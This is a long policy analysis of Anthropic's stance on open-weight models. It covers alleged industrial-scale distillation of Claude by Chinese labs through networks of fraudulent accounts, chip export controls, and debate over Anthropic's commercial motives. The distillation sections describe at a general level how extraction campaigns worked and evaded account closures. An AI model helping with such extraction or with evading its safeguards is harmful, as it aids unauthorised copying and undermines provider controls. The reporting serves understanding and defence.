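An American testing law could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model's weights. The other measures Amodei asked for in July, action against industrial-scale distillation and tighter controls on chips, could make it harder for the lab to train the model. Neither measure is a rule about open weights, but Chinese labs supply most of the leading open-weight models, so slowing those labs also reduces what everyone else can download.

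### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker AI model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student's developer writes many prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The student then predicts each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. After enough examples, the student also handles new problems more like the teacher would.

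A developer can also use the teacher to score several of the student's answers to a problem against a list of criteria, then train the student further so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Distillation saves computing power because another developer has already done the hard part. A lab without access to a stronger model might have its own model attempt a difficult problem hundreds of times and train it on the few attempts that work, whereas a stronger model may provide a working solution in one request. Distillation also requires relatively little text. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 20 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 20 trillion that a large model might process in its main training.

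The student model still has to go through that main training, because a model that handles language and code poorly gains little from a stronger model's answers. Distillation mostly shortens the later stages, so a lab that trains a model on Claude's answers still needs a lot of chips.

### Ordinary use and mass extraction

Developers distil models all the time. Anthropic accepts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the method is legitimate and that leading labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies also use Chinese models to train their own. According to Gordon, Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, which it released on 15 July.

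Unauthorised extraction uses the same training method but differs in how the developer gets the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs buy access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network Anthropic found had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the operators replaced it.

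A single request reveals little about whether the sender is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared the search for distillation to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in an interview for *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026).

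### Anthropic's allegations

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but Anthropic described some of its requests in detail. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers. It also asked Claude for inoffensive ways to respond to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the lab released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

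Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions. In Moonshot's case, information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. However, it described the evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and added, "If distilled models are open-sourced, this risk multiplies". In July Amodei wrote that the open weights were "far less relevant" than the Chinese state's backing for the extraction. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because he was discussing a race between governments, while the February passage also concerned misuse. But the earlier statement shows that Anthropic objected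 to distillation partly because labs might publish the resulting models. Anthropic asked AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers to coordinate their response, and defended controls on chips, but did not ask for a limit on publication.

Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In the letter, Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026).

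Anthropic wanted Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing and to clarify antitrust law, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). Competitors that jointly decide which customers to refuse risk an antitrust case, so American labs wanted to know what they could safely tell one another about suspicious accounts. Neither request would have prevented an American business from using a Qwen model.

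By September Anthropic was alleging five campaigns to distil Claude, with nearly 200 million exchanges in total, 151 million of them by Alibaba. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) adds that a campaign linked to Moonshot had used Claude to analyse surveillance images. The growth may partly reflect better detection, but if these figures are right, closing accounts had not stopped the extraction.

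### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said the groups used proxy accounts and tried to get around models' safeguards. The State Department sent its diplomats a cable that month telling them to draw attention to the problem and naming Moonshot, according to WDEZ's *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026).

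On 22 July Kratsios wrote of Kimi K3, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He did not say in that sentence what the information was. Moonshot denied the accusation, though it had not answered CyberScoop when the site published its own report.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models were appearing too soon after American ones to be the result of copying.

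The dates lend some support to this last argument in K3's case. Because of the June shutdown, the public could use Fable for only about eighteen days before Moonshot announced K3. That was far too late for Fable to influence most of K3's training.

Distillation could still have influenced the final stages of training. The operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would yield more than 11 million in eighteen days. Moonshot had also allegedly been collecting answers from older Claude models since before February. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a review on the forum LessWrong, judged the model "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the best closed models overall. It placed K3 closer to those models in the later stages of training than in the main stage, the pattern distillation would produce.

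Moonshot offered another explanation for K3's strength. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company said changes to the model's design and training had made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. At launch, it had not disclosed its training data. Both explanations could be true. Based on the public evidence, Moonshot probably learned something from Claude, but nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

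### How penalties could reach independent models

Defenders of open weights told Axios they feared that penalties for distillation could also reach independent developers. Such uncertain evidence makes that fear more credible.

Sanctions, the simplest example, normally bar American businesses from dealing with the sanctioned company. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot over Fable, a large American host could not make the agreement that K3's licence requires. The same would be true of any later Moonshot model with similar terms, even one trained without any of Claude's answers. An Entity List entry would be legally narrower, but many companies would probably avoid a listed lab's models anyway.

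Doubts about legality could also affect companies that use another company's model. Inkling learned partly from Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic says Moonshot had been extracting answers from Claude. Nobody has shown that any of Claude's answers influenced Inkling through Kimi. But if the law treated a distilled ability as stolen property, Thinking Machines might have to investigate the history of a model it did not make. Cursor, which built a coding product on a Kimi model, would have the same problem.

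A developer that has not distilled another company's model might also struggle to prove it. The public web now contains a lot of text written with Claude and ChatGPT, so a model trained on recent web pages will pick up some of their patterns even if its developer never had an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. A large lab can keep detailed records of its training data and pay lawyers to defend them, but a small open-weight developer may not be able to.

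The legal basis for calling distillation theft is also unsettled. American copyright law protects human authorship, so a model's answers may not be owned the way a book is. Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a matter for a contract lawsuit. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation either.

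A bill in Congress would fill part of this gap. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a proposal by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, to identify foreign actors that extract "key technical features" of closed, American-owned models and punish them with measures including sanctions, O'Brien reported. The bill is narrower than the critics feared, because it would not cover an American start-up or a foreign lab that learned only from open models.

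But "key technical features" is vague when applied to a collection of answers. Without a fuller definition, it could cover a researcher's few thousand examples as well as the millions Alibaba allegedly collected. A definition based on false identities, evasion of account closures and the scale of collection would protect independent developers better. The administration has publicly made a similar distinction. According to Axios, it accepts small-scale or authorised distillation but treats industrial-scale extraction as theft when it involves fake accounts, evasion or broken terms of service.

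### Amodei's answer to the critics

Amodei says he wants to stop the extraction regardless of what the lab later does with its weights. In his July post for Anthropic, he accepted the industry letter's call for "targeted" legal and commercial measures.

The word "targeted" fits the requests in Anthropic's June letter. Clearer antitrust rules would help labs find fake accounts without affecting published models. Sanctions on a whole company are much harder to call targeted, since they would affect every model it makes and many customers who had copied nothing. Amodei didn't specify a penalty in July, so he and the industry letter's signatories could easily agree on a law against fraudulent accounts and still disagree about putting Moonshot on the Entity List.

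Anthropic and OpenAI's own defences against distillation have had some deterrent effect. In late November The Business Times reported that they had slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but delayed it, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

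Z.ai's delay shows that enforcing a closed model's terms of service can postpone the release of an open-weight model. Anthropic is still free to choose its customers, and no open-weight developer has a right to Claude's answers.

### From chips to capability

Amodei defends chip controls by arguing that, given the scaling laws, China cannot overtake American models without American hardware. His argument holds only if a country with far fewer advanced chips cannot make up the difference by finding much more efficient methods or copying its rivals.

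K3 brought a Chinese lab close to the American frontier despite years of controls, which seems at first to count against Amodei. Anthropic had already argued in its February report that people were wrongly treating such progress as proof that the controls had failed, when much of it depended on abilities copied from American models. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of gaining access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. If he was right, the controls leaked, and K3 doesn't show that Chinese labs could do without American chips.

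Anthropic has supported these controls for years, since well before K3 made open weights a political issue in Washington. It defended them publicly in 2025 and asked Congress for more in the June letter. This record makes it unlikely that the company took up chip controls as a disguised attack on open models.

Amodei did expect the controls to affect the supply of models. In the July post, he wrote that they would also help against misuse by "hampering the training of models that are out of reach of US law". That description covers the strongest Chinese open models, which an American regulator cannot test or stop, though it is not limited to open weights. He rejected a ban on using those models, but the controls he recommended in the same post would reduce the number available.

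Nvidia opposes Amodei on chips as well as on open weights, though it is also Anthropic's strategic partner. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that China was once among Nvidia's largest markets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for embracing Chinese AI. The company gains if Chinese labs can buy its chips, and if hosts around the world buy more of them to run Chinese open models. Its commercial interest is therefore at least as direct as Anthropic's, though that doesn't make either company's argument wrong.

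### The rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese labs could legally avoid some of the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this in November. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,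 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Regulators count linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the limit just by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

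That is enough to run a model like K3 for a fair number of customers, but not to train one quickly. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of thumb. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about two years.

The rule does not restrict the use or publication of weights. It removed a Biden-era export control category for AI model weights, which had never covered published weights. If Moonshot can train another Kimi model, American businesses can download it as freely as the last one.

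Moonshot expects a longer gap between its major releases, and a source cited by The Business Times thought the restrictions could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described developers losing access to chips and model outputs at the same time. This makes both losses worse, because a lab with fewer chips has more reason to distil and a lab that can't distil needs more chips.

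These forecasts come mainly from unnamed people, and the labs may adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. A lab without enough chips to serve its own customers might have a stronger reason to publish its weights, because American hosting companies could then run the model on their own hardware.

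### How much each measure reduces supply

None of these measures would remove a model that people have already downloaded. Better detection of fake accounts would probably hold back open models the least. It delays labs that depend on distillation, perhaps by months, without affecting independent developers.

Sanctions on a lab could cut off most American commercial access to its new models almost immediately, even if customers could still find the files. For a business that relies on a hosting company, this would nearly amount to a ban on that lab's models. The broader effect on open-weight models would depend on how many labs the government sanctioned and how it treated products built on their models.

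Chip controls work more slowly than limits on distillation but affect more developers. The November rule applies to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, so Moonshot could stop distilling, pass every safety test and still be unable to rent enough chips. If major releases do come half as often, existing open models will fall further behind closed ones with each missed release.

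American developers could make up some of the shortfall, since the rule doesn't limit their access to chips. But their best open models trailed the Chinese ones in July, and at least one was trained partly on data from a Chinese model.

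## Whether commercial interest explains Anthropic's position

If Chinese labs released fewer open-weight models, some American businesses would have to pay a closed lab such as Anthropic for work they now do more cheaply. Critics often conclude that Anthropic's safety arguments are a cover for its business. But a company can benefit from a rule it wants for other reasons, and the rule can be good even if the company's motives are selfish.

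### What Anthropic would gain

In July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. That was more than three times the price of Kimi K3, 11 times that of GLM-5.2 and 57 times that of DeepSeek V4.

Some customers were already dividing their work by price. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* reports that Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, recommends using a frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic only for problems that can't otherwise be solved. Dylan Field, who runs the design company Figma, thought many enterprises had realised they were spending too much on AI and had begun to cut back. The article concludes that cheap Chinese or open models were doing the easy 90% of the work and frontier models the hard 10%.

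That split is an impression, not a measurement, but it gives a rough idea of how much revenue Anthropic could lose. A customer that generated a billion output tokens with Fable 5 would pay Anthropic $50,000. If it moved 90% of the work to DeepSeek V4, it would pay Anthropic $5,000 and the DeepSeek host $783.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the leading labs have very little time to earn back what they spend on a model, because rivals a few months behind give away similar models. Anything that held those rivals back would give Anthropic longer to charge frontier prices.

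So far, though, cheap open models have not stopped Anthropic from growing. Its annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. He considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and mostly blamed the quality of its models compared with those of OpenAI and others. On his account, Anthropic's most pressing competitor that summer was OpenAI, which is also a closed lab.

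PitchBook's investment research, *Anthropic* (2026), also suggests that open models threaten the company less than their prices imply. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software development that switching models would not easily displace it. PitchBook expected a lead on benchmarks to fade within six to twelve months, but thought the difficulty of switching would last.

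Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time of the July dispute. It had already announced a confidential filing, and it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by late November. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a rule that raised the company's value by only 1% would be worth $10 billion to shareholders, far more than Anthropic spends on lobbying.

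Anthropic would therefore gain from limits on open models, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much. OpenAI, Google, and American developers of open models, including Nvidia, would also gain from a ban on Chinese models.

### What the letter's signatories earn

Nvidia benefits from open models because people need chips to run them. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Nvidia could offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim was to sell more chips, and that this could push down Anthropic's prices.

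Microsoft rents out computing power, so it can earn money when a customer runs an open model on its cloud, even if the customer pays the model's developer nothing. Amodei made a related point in August, writing that open weights shift some of the concentration of power towards whoever has "the most compute and chips". Some of the signatories who said openness would spread the benefits of AI were companies that would receive a good part of those benefits themselves.

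Anthropic's business model alone does not easily explain its position. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and compete with the same cheap alternatives, yet both signed the industry letter and Anthropic did not. Axios wrote that their signing left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on".

Still, signing was easy for them, since both already published some open models. OpenAI in particular may have wanted the same restrictions as Anthropic but been more careful about its image. The signatures show that a closed lab could easily avoid this dispute, so Anthropic's refusal to sign needs some explanation besides revenue, such as conviction or stubbornness.

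### Evidence about motive

Amodei was cautious about publishing AI research before he founded Anthropic and had a closed-model company to protect. According to a profile from The Information, carried in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he pushed for reviews of whether published information could be dangerous while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. He also kept much of his team's code there private.

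Anthropic had little revenue when Amodei warned the Senate about open models in July 2023. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that the company's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year for three years, from nothing to about $10 billion annualised, which implies around $100 million at the end of 2023. But Anthropic already had investors and planned to sell access to private models, so it had future business to protect.

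Amodei has also taken positions that cost the company money. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The profile in 凤凰网 says that some investors complained Amodei ignored experienced advisers even when the business was under serious threat, and that one thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

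This makes it hard to believe that Amodei simply does whatever pays best. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that he and Jack Clark were not faking. Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys", but Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman's venture firm had invested in the company.

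There is also evidence that competition affects Anthropic's safety decisions. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Frontier Voices quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also showed that Anthropic was unwilling to slow frontier model development unless the whole industry did. He thought the company had played down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

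Some people in the AI safety movement, which supplied most of Anthropic's early staff, have drawn harsher conclusions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan, "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing.

A company that won't act alone has good reason to want a law that binds everyone, whether it sincerely fears the technology but would lose too much by stopping while others continue, or wants its rivals to bear the same costs. Anthropic's request for mandatory tests fits both descriptions, so we can infer little about its motive from the request.

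Anthropic's legal structure does not settle the question either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Outside investors therefore can't easily force the founders to put profit first, though the founders could choose to do so and would be responsible for that choice.

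Amodei's July post may be the best single piece of evidence against a purely commercial motive. He publicly dismissed a ban on business use of open-weight models while officials were considering one for Chinese models, and admitted that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". A company interested only in profit could have kept quiet. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had asked for the same restrictions in private, and the reporting on its lobbying doesn't rule that out.

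### The August exchange

In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of wanting power more than money. Kahn reported that Baker said on the All-In podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as evidence of a plan in which Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. David Sacks, a co-host, called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

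Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, also disputed it. Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", but said several serious people had heard some version of the story and found it believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging. That is weak evidence, because Baker heard the remark second-hand from people he did not name, and a rumour can fit someone's public views without being true.

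Baker also argued that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely, according to Webull. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that the choice between the two is a false one, because fair institutions can take power away from individuals. He gave the example of a court system, which can seem elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice.

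Amodei then described Anthropic's proposals as attempts to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and the tests Anthropic had recommended to the government were stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also wanted any agreement on the pace of AI development to slow the best models and let the others catch up. He said this would hurt the leading labs' business and help their challengers, "including open-weights!"

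Amodei wrote that open models alone were "nowhere near a sufficient solution" to the concentration of power, but that the right rules would constrain frontier companies and "leave room for open-weights models". He also strongly supported what he understood to be the Trump administration's plan, which included testing open-weight models as they approached the frontier.

The exemptions are good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to overload start-ups with paperwork. They are less relevant to the rivals that most threaten its prices, because Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba are very large companies. A smaller developer's model would also face the stricter tests once it came near the frontier, which is when it would start to take Anthropic's best customers. But delays would hurt Anthropic too. In June, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that labs recover much of a model's cost in its first few months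 on sale, which would make every week of waiting expensive.

Baker had also blamed Amodei's warnings for public hostility to AI. Amodei replied that the public distrusted companies and governments generally, and that an advertisement promising to cure cancer would not change this. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote (quoted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma, 2026).

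Sacks answered on 17 August with nine points. *分散还是集中* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language account published by Yicai, reports that he accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. Sacks said critics objected to an industry using rules to keep competitors out, not to all regulation. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry with concentrated interests and ample resources can come to control its own regulation because the public is too scattered to resist. Sacks said Anthropic understood this well, and pointed to its hiring of former Biden officials and its network of sympathetic organisations.

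He also argued that a "DMV for AI" would create queues that would handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same limits, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", according to Kahn.

Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He granted that large restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than small ones and have more political influence, but thought the public was still better off with food safety rules. Most people also accept driving licences and vehicle inspections. On China, he noted that the country already had some AI laws stricter than American ones, and that the United States had won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

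Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had never directly addressed the remark Baker attributed to him, although Anthropic had denied it. Amodei also did not explain how rules could leave room for an open model that matched frontier models but failed its tests. Sacks's points, as 高 reports them, do not address the exemptions for smaller companies, which would keep many developers out of the queue. Kahn's comparisons leave out the feature of open weights that caused the dispute, which is that nobody can withdraw a published model the way an inspector can close a restaurant or take a car off the road.

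### Motive and the merits of a policy

Stigler's theory of capture does not depend on anyone's sincerity. A testing law that keeps good competitors out and makes nobody safer is a bad law, even if Amodei believes everything he has said about biological weapons. Anthropic's shareholders could also get richer from a good law, one that prevents an attack without imposing an unreasonable burden. Likewise, Nvidia may be right that defenders need open models, even though it has an interest in selling chips.

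Sacks argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies in place of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, companies wouldn't have to wait for approval, but it works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reported. Liability could also weigh heavily on open-weight developers if courts held them responsible for altered copies of their models, which was one of the main objections to SB 1047.

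A company's motive matters more when outsiders have to take its word for something. They can check for themselves that published weights can't be recalled, but they can't check the records behind Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and Alibaba extracted answers from Claude on a huge scale. Anthropic would profit from penalties against both companies, so officials should have someone independent examine those records before penalizing either.
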